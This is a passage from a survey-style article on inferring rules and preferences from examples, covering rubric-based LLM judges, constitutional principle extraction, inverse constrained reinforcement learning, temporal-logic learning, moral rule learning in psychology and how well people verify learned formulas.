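where the columns of E are the vectors, m is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding a copy of it leaves the score at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion, at right angles to the first, raises it to 1.10. After 70 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, new criteria no longer raised the score. The method then organised about 60 criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy, following instructions and clear structure.

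They tested the rubrics on four benchmarks. In RewardBench 2, the judge has to find the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The other three are RewardBench; RM-Bench, which controls for length and formatting; and JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness. The last two rows show results for neural reward models.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | Average of the four |
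|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, a prompt written by experts | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubrics | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, learned rubrics | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no criteria | 43.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, learned rubrics | 45.4% | 61.8% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
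| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B, using rubrics derived from 70 preference pairs, beat Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. They call this a 370,000-fold reduction in data.

That figure is misleading because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4 per cent without any of the 70 pairs. The rubrics added 6.5 points, and a prompt that experts wrote without using the pairs added 4.5. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the experts' prompt scored higher than the rubrics on RewardBench 2, by 83.2 to 82.3 per cent, but lower on average. The learned headings are also sensible but unsurprising, so the examples may have contributed less than the model's existing knowledge of what people like.

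How much the rubrics help depends on the judge. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, they raised the score on RewardBench 2 by less than two points, to 45.4 per cent. A neural reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5 per cent, and it averaged higher across the four benchmarks than any judge using rubrics. On RewardBench 2, the rubric judges had the advantage of answering each question ten times and taking a majority vote, whereas a neural reward model needs only one pass.

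Later work tries to make rubrics more reliable. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model that reasons before judging became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written. *C2* therefore uses about 5,000 preference pairs to generate both helpful and misleading rubrics for training. Its version of Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5 per cent on the same four benchmarks, as high as with rubrics from a model four times larger. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) learns a numerical weight for each rubric, so a reader can see how much each one affected a score, but reports that neural reward models still lead on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

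### Why a list of principles is not yet a rule

Suppose a constitution asks for answers that are accurate, concise and friendly. One answer is more accurate, and the other is more concise and friendlier. If each principle counts equally, the second answer wins two to one. If accuracy takes priority, the first one wins. The constitution doesn't specify which method to use, so a language model applying it could choose either answer.

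Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of using written principles to predict people's choices. They used six language models to extract lists of 30 principles from each of three datasets. They then applied each list either by having a language model read all of it or by taking a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods picked the same answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The language model matched people's choices in 64.5 per cent of pairs and the majority vote in 60.7 per cent. Some of the language model's accuracy may therefore have come from its own preferences, which are not in the list.

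Better principles narrowed the gap between the two methods. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and had a language model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing where they failed. Agreement between the methods rose to 78 per cent, and accuracy was then 65.5 per cent for the language model and 64.6 per cent for the vote. The vote was slightly less accurate but is more transparent, because anyone can recount it.

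They also tried decision trees, which ask one question at a time and are usually easy to read. They prove, however, that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among d principles, when d is odd and every principle votes. For 31 principles, that is at least 32,768 endpoints, even though the rule is simply to count the votes.

### One principle, two judges

Even with a fixed voting method, the wording of a principle can support conflicting judgments. Suppose judges use the principle "avoid harmful detail" to compare two answers about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One answer names bleach and ammonia and explains that together they release a toxic gas. The other warns only that some cleaners are dangerous together. One judge might reject the first answer because it explains how to make a toxic gas, while another might prefer it because people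 need the names to avoid an accident.

By contrast, every machine that runs the automaton for the drying rule will reject the sequence brown, blue, yellow, without having to interpret the word "since". The predicates in a symbolic rule can still be uncertain. SYNAPSE used neural networks to find the sidewalk in a photograph, but its code fixed how the answers combined, and a person could check the sidewalk detector separately. With a written principle, the language model both defines "harmful" and judges whether an answer fits that definition.

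Disagreements like the one about cleaners are common. Clifford and colleagues had six language models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both marked a principle as relevant, they chose the same answer 72 per cent of the time. A single model run twice chose the same answer only 80.5 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model and the rest from different interpretations.

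Models also disagree about how to apply longer and more carefully written rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against the OpenAI Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5 per cent of responses. If Claude were just stricter, flagging everything o3 did and more, they would have disagreed on only 12.6 per cent, so each must have flagged many responses that the other accepted.

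Instructions on how to interpret the rules can help models apply them more consistently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 rules from a constitution to test scenarios. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the scenarios, and guidance on interpretation reduced the disagreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain that such guidance can't remove disagreement completely, because rules of interpretation are also written in general terms and need interpreting too.

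### Reasons or coincidences

Even if all judges applied a principle in the same way, it might not be the reason for people's choices. Findeis and colleagues say that their method does not show causality, and that quite different lists of principles can explain the same data equally well. Clifford and colleagues found such a case in PRISM. A list extracted by DeepSeek v3.1, which included understanding the user's concern and attention to relationships, matched 65.7 per cent of the choices. One extracted by GPT-4o mini, which included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow, matched 66.0 per cent.

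Asking people for their reasons gives more direct evidence. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares extracted features with reasons that people had written down. The method first trains a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair, and a language model describes each feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

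Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural reward model reached 0.766, so the readable features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. In one dataset, people had explained their choices, and at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60 per cent of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This suggests many features reflect real reasons, although a language model judged the matches and people don't always know why they chose something.

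Some features that predict people's choices are probably not the reasons for them. In the same dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. "Avoid mentioning sustainability" would predict these choices well, but it would be a bad principle for answering a question about farming.

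A principle can also describe people's choices correctly even though nobody should adopt it. On LMArena, a website where users compare language models, answers that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win, and the winning answer was often unsafe. A learner is therefore unlikely to extract "avoid harmful detail" from these votes. Movva and colleagues say that Inverse Constitutional AI missed this preference against refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that such votes do little to encourage less harmful answers.

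Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. This raised accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent without lowering the other scores. Because they changed only those votes, this is causal evidence that training on the original votes made the reward model score unsafe answers higher.

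The experiment doesn't show why people voted that way. To find out, researchers would have to change one trait at a time, for example by adding a sentence about sustainability to one of two identical answers, and see whether people's choices changed. Datasets of past choices can't provide this evidence because the answers in each pair usually differ in many ways.

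## What examples cannot settle

Demonstrations, like people's choices between written answers, rarely show the reasons behind them. Suppose the porters who carry meals from a hospital kitchen to a ward always take the main corridor, although a side door leads straight there. A learner that watches them might infer a rule against using the side door. It would be assuming that the porters could have used the door, would have benefited from using it, knew about it, and avoided it because of a rule. Any of these assumptions could be false without changing what the learner observes.

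If no one in the examples uses a door, it may be locked rather than forbidden. In the maximum-entropy model, a lock and a ban both remove a route, so the learner can distinguish them only if its model of the building already includes the lock. For the same reason, Scobee and Sastry's method treats the limits of a car's engine and the legal speed limit alike.

The porters may have nothing to gain from the shortcut, perhaps because they have to collect trays at the far end of the corridor anyway. A learner that doesn't know about the trays would wrongly infer a rule, as with the wet grass in the car park. Watching people with different errands helps, because if doctors, cleaners and visitors avoid the door too, it is less likely that the shortcut is useless to all of them. Lindner and colleagues assume this kind of variety in their driving example, where drivers have their own routes and preferences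 but share the rules of the road.

The porters may not know where the door leads. The formula assumes that people choose among all possible routes, so it counts a route they don't know about as one they rejected.

The porters may instead use the corridor out of habit. Suppose that, without a rule, a porter would take the side door on half of all trips. If the porter makes a fresh choice each time, ten trips by the corridor multiply the odds of a ban on the side door by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the porter chose once and has repeated that choice ever since, the ten trips are one piece of evidence and only double the odds. Methods that treat demonstrations as independent would use the factor of 1,024 in both cases.

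Avoiding a danger can also look like following a rule. If the floor behind the door is slippery, porters have a good reason to keep away, but nobody would blame one who took the risk. People blur the distinction between dangerous and forbidden actions when they pass on what they know, as Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) found in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*. They told participants about an action that was dangerous for imaginary creatures called Glerks, such as eating poisonous purple berries, and asked what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Each later participant learned about the danger only from an earlier participant's message and then wrote a new one, for four generations.

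Over successive generations, the messages increasingly left out the danger and kept only the instruction to avoid the action. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that the action was forbidden was 3.48 among people who only read the original text and 4.32 in the fourth generation, while agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. A learner that receives instructions instead of demonstrations may therefore mistake a warning for a norm.

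### When more demonstrations don't help

More data would correct some of these mistakes, but it can't distinguish between two rules that predict exactly the same observations. A rule is identifiable if no other rule makes the same predictions.

On a map with no lava, the rules "never touch lava" and "lava is fine" allow the same trajectories and give each one the same probability. No number of demonstrations on that map will change the learner's odds between the two rules. The same problem arises if every red tile is hot and every hot tile is red. A demonstrator who avoids these tiles may be following a rule about colour or a rule about heat, and the learner could tell which only from a map with a cool red tile or a hot tile of another colour.

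On most maps, far more than two rules fit the demonstrations. Suppose an 8-by-8 grid has 40 tiles that no demonstrator visited and that lie on no route better than the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrators always take the best permitted route, each of these tiles could be forbidden or allowed without changing what they do. That leaves 2⁴⁰ possible sets of forbidden tiles, or about a trillion.

Researchers usually choose the smallest set of constraints. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim of this kind of learning as finding the minimal set that explains the expert's behaviour. All 40 tiles then count as allowed. Nothing in the demonstrations supports this convention, and if one of the tiles hides a drop, a robot that follows the convention can go over it.

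People have no single convention for judging actions that the rules don't mention. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told adults about a farm whose mice have only two rules. When the rules said that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, people rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn at 1.93 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. When the rules said that mice must not visit the red and yellow barns, the average was 5.74. This makes sense if people assume that whoever teaches the rules knows them all and mentions the most informative ones. A porter who is just delivering meals isn't choosing what to mention, so a learner can't draw the same conclusion from what the porter doesn't do.

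A constraint can also hide how much people want the thing it limits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions and a rule that the second may make up at most 75 per cent of a person's choices. Under the maximum-entropy model without the rule, people choose the second action 75 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. With the rule, they also choose it 75 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 5 points or by 50. The behaviour is identical in all three cases, so an observer cannot tell from it how large the reward is or whether there is a rule. The paper proves that the reward becomes harder to identify in this way whenever demonstrators reach such a limit.

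### Temporal rules from good examples alone

Temporal rules are harder still, because there are infinitely many of them. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites Gold's 1967 proof that no method can be sure of eventually identifying the right automaton or temporal formula from acceptable examples alone. Such examples can reveal that a rule is too strict, because an acceptable run that breaks it will turn up sooner or later, but they can't reveal that a rule is too loose, because every acceptable run satisfies it.

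One response is to choose the tightest rule, which accepts all the examples and cannot be narrowed without rejecting one of them. Without further limits, this rule accepts the examples and nothing else. Roy and colleagues therefore also limit the number of memory states, as Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed in 2018. Their method starts with the one-state automaton that accepts everything. A SAT solver then looks for an automaton within the limit that accepts all the examples but only some of the sequences the current one accepts. The search repeats with each new automaton until the solver proves that no tighter one exists.

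The limit determines how far the result generalises. Suppose the only example is the robot's path blue, brown, yellow.

| Largest number of states allowed | A tightest automaton accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every sequence |
| 2 | Any sequence that ends in an odd number of yellow tiles in a row |
| 5 | Only blue, brown, yellow |

None of these is the drying rule. With two states, there is also more than one tightest automaton. One that accepts every sequence with an odd number of tiles is just as tight, because neither of the two accepts everything the other does. More examples would rule out both, but choosing the tightest automaton would still tend to turn whatever the demonstrators happened to do into a requirement. If they all finished on a yellow tile, the learner might require that, although the drying rule doesn't restrict where a run ends.

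Choosing a rule by description length alone leads to the opposite mistake of selecting "true". Roy and colleagues use tightness to prevent this, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' DISS uses surprise.

### Why narrow rules make examples more likely

Probability can show how strongly the examples favour a narrow rule. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, describes a friend who owns dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one was the most likely to produce them.

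If a hypothesis covers a certain number of equally likely cases, the probability of n particular examples is

P(examples | hypothesis) = 1 / (number of cases)ⁿ

The six-sided die therefore makes the 12 rolls (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely as the ten-sided die does, but only (7/6)¹², or about 6, times as likely as the seven-sided die does. If the friend has one die of each size, the probability that she is rolling the six-sided one is 83 per cent. Psychologists use the term "size principle" for this preference for the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples.

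Children learning a word seem to take several similar examples as evidence that its meaning is narrow. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. After one example they applied the word to dogs in general, but after three Dalmatians they applied it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence.

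The size principle can also favour a combination of features over either feature alone. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a model of how infants learn patterns in made-up three-syllable words. With ten syllables, 100 possible words end in "di", 100 begin with a repeated syllable, and 10 do both. Each word like "ba-ba-di" is therefore ten times as likely under the combined pattern as under either pattern alone. But if every red tile is hot and every hot tile is red, the principle favours none of "red", "hot" and "red and hot", because they cover exactly the same tiles.

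Scobee and Sastry's likelihood works in the same way. The size principle favours more prohibitions when the examples are demonstrations, because the narrow hypothesis then permits only a small set of trajectories, but fewer when they are labelled violations, because it then forbids only a small set of acts.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people generalise from violations in this way. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 creatures. In three of the four versions, the creatures belonged to two groups, and about 35 per cent of each group had a feature such as a ribbon. They then played a video that showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. The rule might ban ribbons for everyone or only for that group.

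When the group makes up 20 per cent of the island, it has seven of the 35 ribbon-wearers. Each violation is then five times as likely under the narrow rule, so four violations give odds of 5⁴, or 625 to 1, in favour of that rule. The table compares people's answers with this calculation, which treats the two rules as equally likely beforehand and the violations as random draws.

| Group's share of the island | Odds in favour of the narrow rule | Calculated probability that the rule covers both groups | People who applied it to the other group |
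|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

People's answers moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than the calculation implies. Partington and colleagues also found that adults and children inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model would. Seven- and eight-year-olds took account of the group's size, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of size.

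### "Do not cause" or "do not allow"

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that the size principle explains why many moral rules forbid people to do something but don't require them to stop others from doing it. Someone who must not break promises, for example, needn't prevent other people from breaking theirs.

A child could learn this from adults' objections. Suppose people in a playground drop ten pieces of litter on an average day and walk past another 30 without picking them up. They break the rule "don't drop litter" ten times and the rule "don't leave litter lying there" 40 times. If adults object to violations at random, an objection to a particular dropped piece is four times as likely if the rule is "don't drop litter". Three such objections favour that rule by 64 to 1.

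In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that people draw moral distinctions by this kind of inference. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the research, describes experiments in which participants saw violations of a rule and then judged new cases. When the violations showed someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome unless the examples had included such failures.

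In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred the rule "do not cause this" from a single intentional violation. The size principle gives only modest odds for this rule after one example, so participants probably expected such a rule from the start. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from the other rules they know. In one experiment, some participants first learned three rules against causing an outcome, and others learned three rules against allowing one. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing something. The effect was larger after three such rules than after one. In another study, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

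These results show that experience can shape the expectation, but not that children acquire it from experience. In Lopez's account, the philosopher John Mikhail argues that an innate moral faculty is a better explanation because people's moral judgments depend on such complex distinctions, like the one between means and side effects. Lopez replies that general learning mechanisms can extract a great deal from sparse evidence. But the size principle only helps a learner choose among rules they can already represent. A child with no concept of intention can't consider a rule against intentional harm, however many examples support it.

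The calculation also assumes that adults object at random. A parent is more likely to notice a child dropping a wrapper than walking past one. If parents rarely notice children walking past wrappers, their silence about it is weak evidence about the rule.

May notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning must also explain the broader rules that cover them. He also doubts that people revise their morals mainly by collecting examples. Attitudes to gay people in the United States changed across age groups and religions, and he attributes much of this change to people noticing that they loved a gay child or friend but disapproved of same-sex relationships.

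*Learning social rules* raises a different objection: it may be rational to learn an arbitrary rule from examples, but people should judge a moral rule by its purpose. If the playground rule is meant to keep the playground clean, a person who understands it has a reason to pick up litter even if no adult has ever objected to leaving it there. A learner that only fits examples of violations has no basis for inferring that reason, because the examples don't include the rule's purpose.

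### Asking about the cases that matter

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for the right example to turn up. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, designed a method for people who can't write or check a formula but can say whether a particular run is acceptable. It works as follows:

1. The person labels ten initial runs.
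2. The learner lists the formulas, up to a size limit, that agree with all the labels. It takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such run, the two mean the same thing, and it drops the rival without asking.
4. Otherwise, the person labels the run, and the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis was wrong, the rival replaces it.
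5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't tell any remaining formula from its hypothesis.

Suppose a delivery robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At some point the learner's hypothesis is only that a delivery must follow every pickup. The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies this hypothesis but breaks the true rule, so a label rejecting the run rules out this hypothesis. Learning the rule took 20 labels, or 16 when the learner also received a hint that every pickup needs a later delivery.

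Roy and Huang prove that the method finds the correct formula if that formula is within the size limit and the answers are right. In the worst case, each answer removes only one possible meaning, but most answers remove many. The longest searches began with about 5 million formulas, and 23 questions would reduce that list to one if each question halved it.

In tests on 36 formulas with a simulated teacher, the method found every one. It needed 16.2 labels on average, including the initial ten, and never more than 32 when its queries could use any sequence of events, and 12.5 when they were limited to sequences possible in a particular simulated world. A quicker version that compared the hypothesis with only three alternatives before stopping succeeded in 92 of 100 trials with arbitrary sequences, but in only 40 of 80 trials in the simulated worlds.

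Random checks are a poor substitute for these questions. If a formula passes 60 random tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on no more than about 5 per cent of such runs. But the quicker versions of the method returned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated worlds, and 60 tests exposed only three of them, while 300 tests exposed only 21. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most 0.2 per cent of random runs, but even such rare errors matter if they occur on the runs where the robot touches lava.

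Hints about the kind of rule can reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but incorrect hints can keep it from finding the right rule. When the learner used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed up to 16 per cent fewer labels. When it used incorrect hints about the type of rule in the same way, it found the right formula in only 74 of 100 runs with arbitrary sequences and 43 of 80 in the simulated worlds. Incorrect hints did not cause such failures when the learner used them only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first.

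Learning from real people would be harder because a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the correct formula. The simulated teacher in the experiments never made a mistake. The experiments also set the learner's size limit just one symbol above the length of the true formula. If that length were unknown, the limit might be too low to include the correct formula or so high that the list of formulas becomes unmanageable. Raising the limit from eight symbols to nine increased one list to 31 million formulas.

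### What questions cannot reveal

A learner can't tell some rules apart however many questions it asks. In a simulated taxi world, "eventually drop off the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger, then drop them off" agree on every possible run, because the taxi can't drop off someone it hasn't picked up. Roy and Huang count either formula as correct, which is reasonable in that world. The ambiguity matters more on the map without lava. A learner that may ask only about runs that are possible on that map can't ask about lava. If it may ask about any sequence of colours, one question about a red tile would help, provided that "red" is one of its predicates.

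A missing predicate is a more serious problem because the learner can ask questions only in its existing vocabulary. Suppose the hospital lets porters use the side door during the day but not at night, when patients are asleep behind it. The learner records which doors a porter uses but not the time, so if a supervisor accepts a daytime trip through the side door and rejects a nighttime one, the two records are identical. No formula can fit both labels, and the list of candidate formulas becomes empty. An empty list shows that something is wrong, but a mistake by the supervisor could equally have caused it.

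The learner may also find a false rule that fits the examples. If the porters happened to carry tea on the daytime trips and the learner has a predicate for tea, "use the side door only when carrying tea" explains every label. The learner might then ask whether a porter may use the side door without tea. The supervisor can't answer properly without knowing the time, and will probably assume one. If the supervisor assumes it is night and says no, the answer supports the false rule.

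An open question is more likely to expose the problem. For one kind of hint, Roy and Huang's learner asks which event should not happen, and when. The supervisor could reply "not while the patients are asleep", which names the missing condition. But the reply must then be translated into a formula, which can use only the predicates the method already has. Roy and Huang assume a correct translation is available and don't test this step. Modak and colleagues' SYNAPSE asks the user to define an unfamiliar term, but someone would still have to supply a clock or a way to detect sleeping patients. A supervisor who has only worked days also might not think of the condition.

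## Whether people and machines can check an inferred rule

Reading the learned rule may help even if the hospital supervisor never thinks of the missing condition. Anyone who works on the ward and sees "use the side door only when carrying tea" will doubt that tea is the reason. This chance to catch mistakes is a main argument for symbolic rules, but it depends on several abilities. People need to understand each part of a rule and predict which trajectories it permits, which is harder. A machine may be able to prove that every permitted trajectory has some property, such as never touching lava. Anyone who finds a mistake also needs to fix it without changing the rest of the rule.

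| | Temporal formula | Logic program | Reward program | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Easy only if it is short and the reader knows the notation | Easy one rule at a time, given definitions of the predicates | Easy line by line, though comments can mislead | Only through approximate features |
| Predict | Easy for one trajectory, hard for all of them | Easy for one case, harder when rules interact | Running the code gives a score, but behaviour depends on planning | The same as for a reward program |
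| Prove | Automatic, though slow for large formulas | Automatic for a limited number of objects | Possible for simple code, impossible in general | Possible for some small networks |
| Repair | Easy if "and" joins the parts | Easy unless other rules depend on the one that changes | Easy to edit, but the numbers trade off against one another | Needs new data or changes to features, then retraining |

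### Reading a formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who already knew linear temporal logic. They asked students on a university logic course and researchers in fields such as verification and robotics to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
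|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

Many of the mistakes involved "until". About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 in the later group, thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. Someone who makes this mistake wouldn't see that "not yellow until brown" is too strict a version of the drying rule. Others thought that x had to stop being true when y began. People also added an "always" that wasn't in the formula, or left one out when they wrote their own. Without "always", the formula "not red" applies only to the first step, so a robot could obey it and walk into lava on the second.

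Checking an inferred formula mostly means translating it into English, which is easier than translating English into a formula. Correcting it by hand requires writing a formula, and even the researchers made mistakes in more than a quarter of the formulas they wrote.

### Predicting everything a rule permits

A person can know what a formula means and still be unable to tell whether it is safe. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to the usual operators. A typical rule might be "between steps 5 and 10, stay more than two squares from every red player".

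The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw a map of a capture-the-flag game and a formula that limited the blue team's plans. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting caught by red players, who never moved. For each of 30 formulas, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some such plan would lose, or no plan could obey it.

They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the formulas in the experiment guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a formula guaranteed a win would have scored about 50 per cent.

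People did much better on formulas that guaranteed a win than on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But finding one winning plan doesn't show that the others win too. This bias is a serious problem for safety checks because people are most likely to miss the dangerous rules.

The researchers also presented formulas as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither format made a significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News that the formulas amounted to no more than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

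The researchers also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable or made similar claims. None had tested whether anyone but its authors could interpret the formulas.

*STL*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), tried to make people think harder. Its 55 participants played a similar game in which they judged a formula safe or unsafe, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some had to draw three winning trajectories that obeyed the formula before they could call it safe, or one losing trajectory before they could call it unsafe. Participants scored 67 per cent when the software checked their drawings, 66 per cent when they drew without feedback, and 62 per cent when they drew nothing. These differences were not significant, and drawing roughly doubled the time people took.

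Drawing three winning trajectories, like finding one, doesn't rule out a losing trajectory. Without feedback, a third of the drawings didn't even obey the formula. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If even that robot couldn't lose by being caught, the participant only had to check the time limit.

These experiments tested mostly inexperienced people in a single session with an abstract game, so they don't show how well a trained safety engineer would do. But the participants knew exactly what counted as success, while people doing real tasks may also be unsure what they want the rule to achieve.

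Explanations may not solve the problem either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations that a language model wrote from the output of a symbolic learner. Participants learned tasks such as finding a clog in a network of pipes, either with these explanations, with explanations by experts, or on their own. According to the paper's title, the language model's explanations "do not yet suffice".

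### A bracket in the wrong place

A machine can search for the trajectories that people miss. Two formulas that Cho and colleagues learned with ILCL show how this works. In their first navigation task, the true and learned formulas differ in where the brackets go:

True: (always avoid red) and (avoid blue until green)

Learned: ((always avoid red) and avoid blue) until green

The learned version usually keeps the ban on red in force after the robot reaches green, although it seems to lift it. The definition of "until" in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) requires the left side to hold only at the steps before the right side comes true. If the robot first reaches green at step 5, "always avoid red" must hold at the start, which means the robot must avoid red for the whole run. The two formulas therefore agree.

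The learned formula and the true rule can disagree if the robot starts on green. The left side of the learned formula then has no earlier step at which it must hold, so the formula is true whatever the robot does next. The robot can drive straight into red, which the true rule still forbids.

An automatic equivalence check looks for a run that one formula accepts and the other rejects. It turns both formulas into automata, which ILCL already does for every formula it trains a policy on, and runs them side by side. It then searches the pairs of memory states for one where the automata disagree. Here it could find this run:

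| Robot's position | Memory state for the true rule | Memory state for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | Green not reached | Nothing seen yet |
| Green | Green reached, red still forbidden | Satisfied whatever happens next |
| Red | Broken | Satisfied whatever happens next |

The reverse search, for runs that obey the true rule but break the learned one, finds none. The two searches prove that the learned rule is too loose only when the robot starts on green.

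This comparison treats "near red" and the other predicates as identical in both formulas, but the learned distances differ slightly. The learned rule is stricter about red, since the robot must stay more than 0.205 away instead of 0.2. It is looser about green, which counts as reached at a distance of 0.081 instead of 0.08. A robot that comes no closer to green than 0.0805 and then enters blue would obey the learned formula but break the true one. Either this or a start on green could explain the 1.3 per cent of trajectories that did so.

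### A formula that accepts the reverse order

The rule in the second navigation task was to visit red, green and blue in that order:

True: eventually (red and eventually (green and eventually blue))

Learned: ((eventually blue) until green) until red

Few readers could tell from the learned formula that it sometimes accepts the colours in reverse order. In the table, a dash means a step on none of the colours.

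| Run | True rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| –, red, green, blue | Accepts | Accepts |
| red | Rejects | Accepts |
| –, red, blue, green | Rejects | Accepts |
| blue, green, red | Rejects | Accepts |
| blue, –, green, –, red | Rejects | Rejects |

The formula accepts blue, green, red because the part in brackets, "(eventually blue) until green", holds at every step before red, as required, and the robot then reaches red. The bracketed part holds on blue because the robot is at blue and green comes next. It holds on green because "until" needs nothing more once its right side is true.

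With gaps between the colours, the reverse order fails. On the uncoloured step just before red, there is no green still to come, so the part in brackets is false. If the robot starts on uncoloured ground and always crosses uncoloured ground between colours, the two formulas agree, apart from small differences in distance. A machine can check this by adding the condition to the search as a third automaton. The learned formula therefore gives the right answer on many runs because of how far apart the coloured regions are, which has little to do with the task. When the researchers tested trajectories that obeyed the learned formula, 18.5 per cent broke the true rule.

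Outside an experiment, nobody has the true formula to compare with the learned one, but an engineer may know part of it. An engineer who knows only that the robot must never touch red can search for a run that touches red and that the first learned formula accepts. The search would find the same run, which goes from green to red.

If nobody checks the learned formula in this way, later proofs can make matters worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a program checking a plan against the wrong formula can report no violation even though the plan is unsafe. It would approve a plan to start on green and drive through red, and people might not look further because the plan had been called "verified".

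### Letting people judge examples

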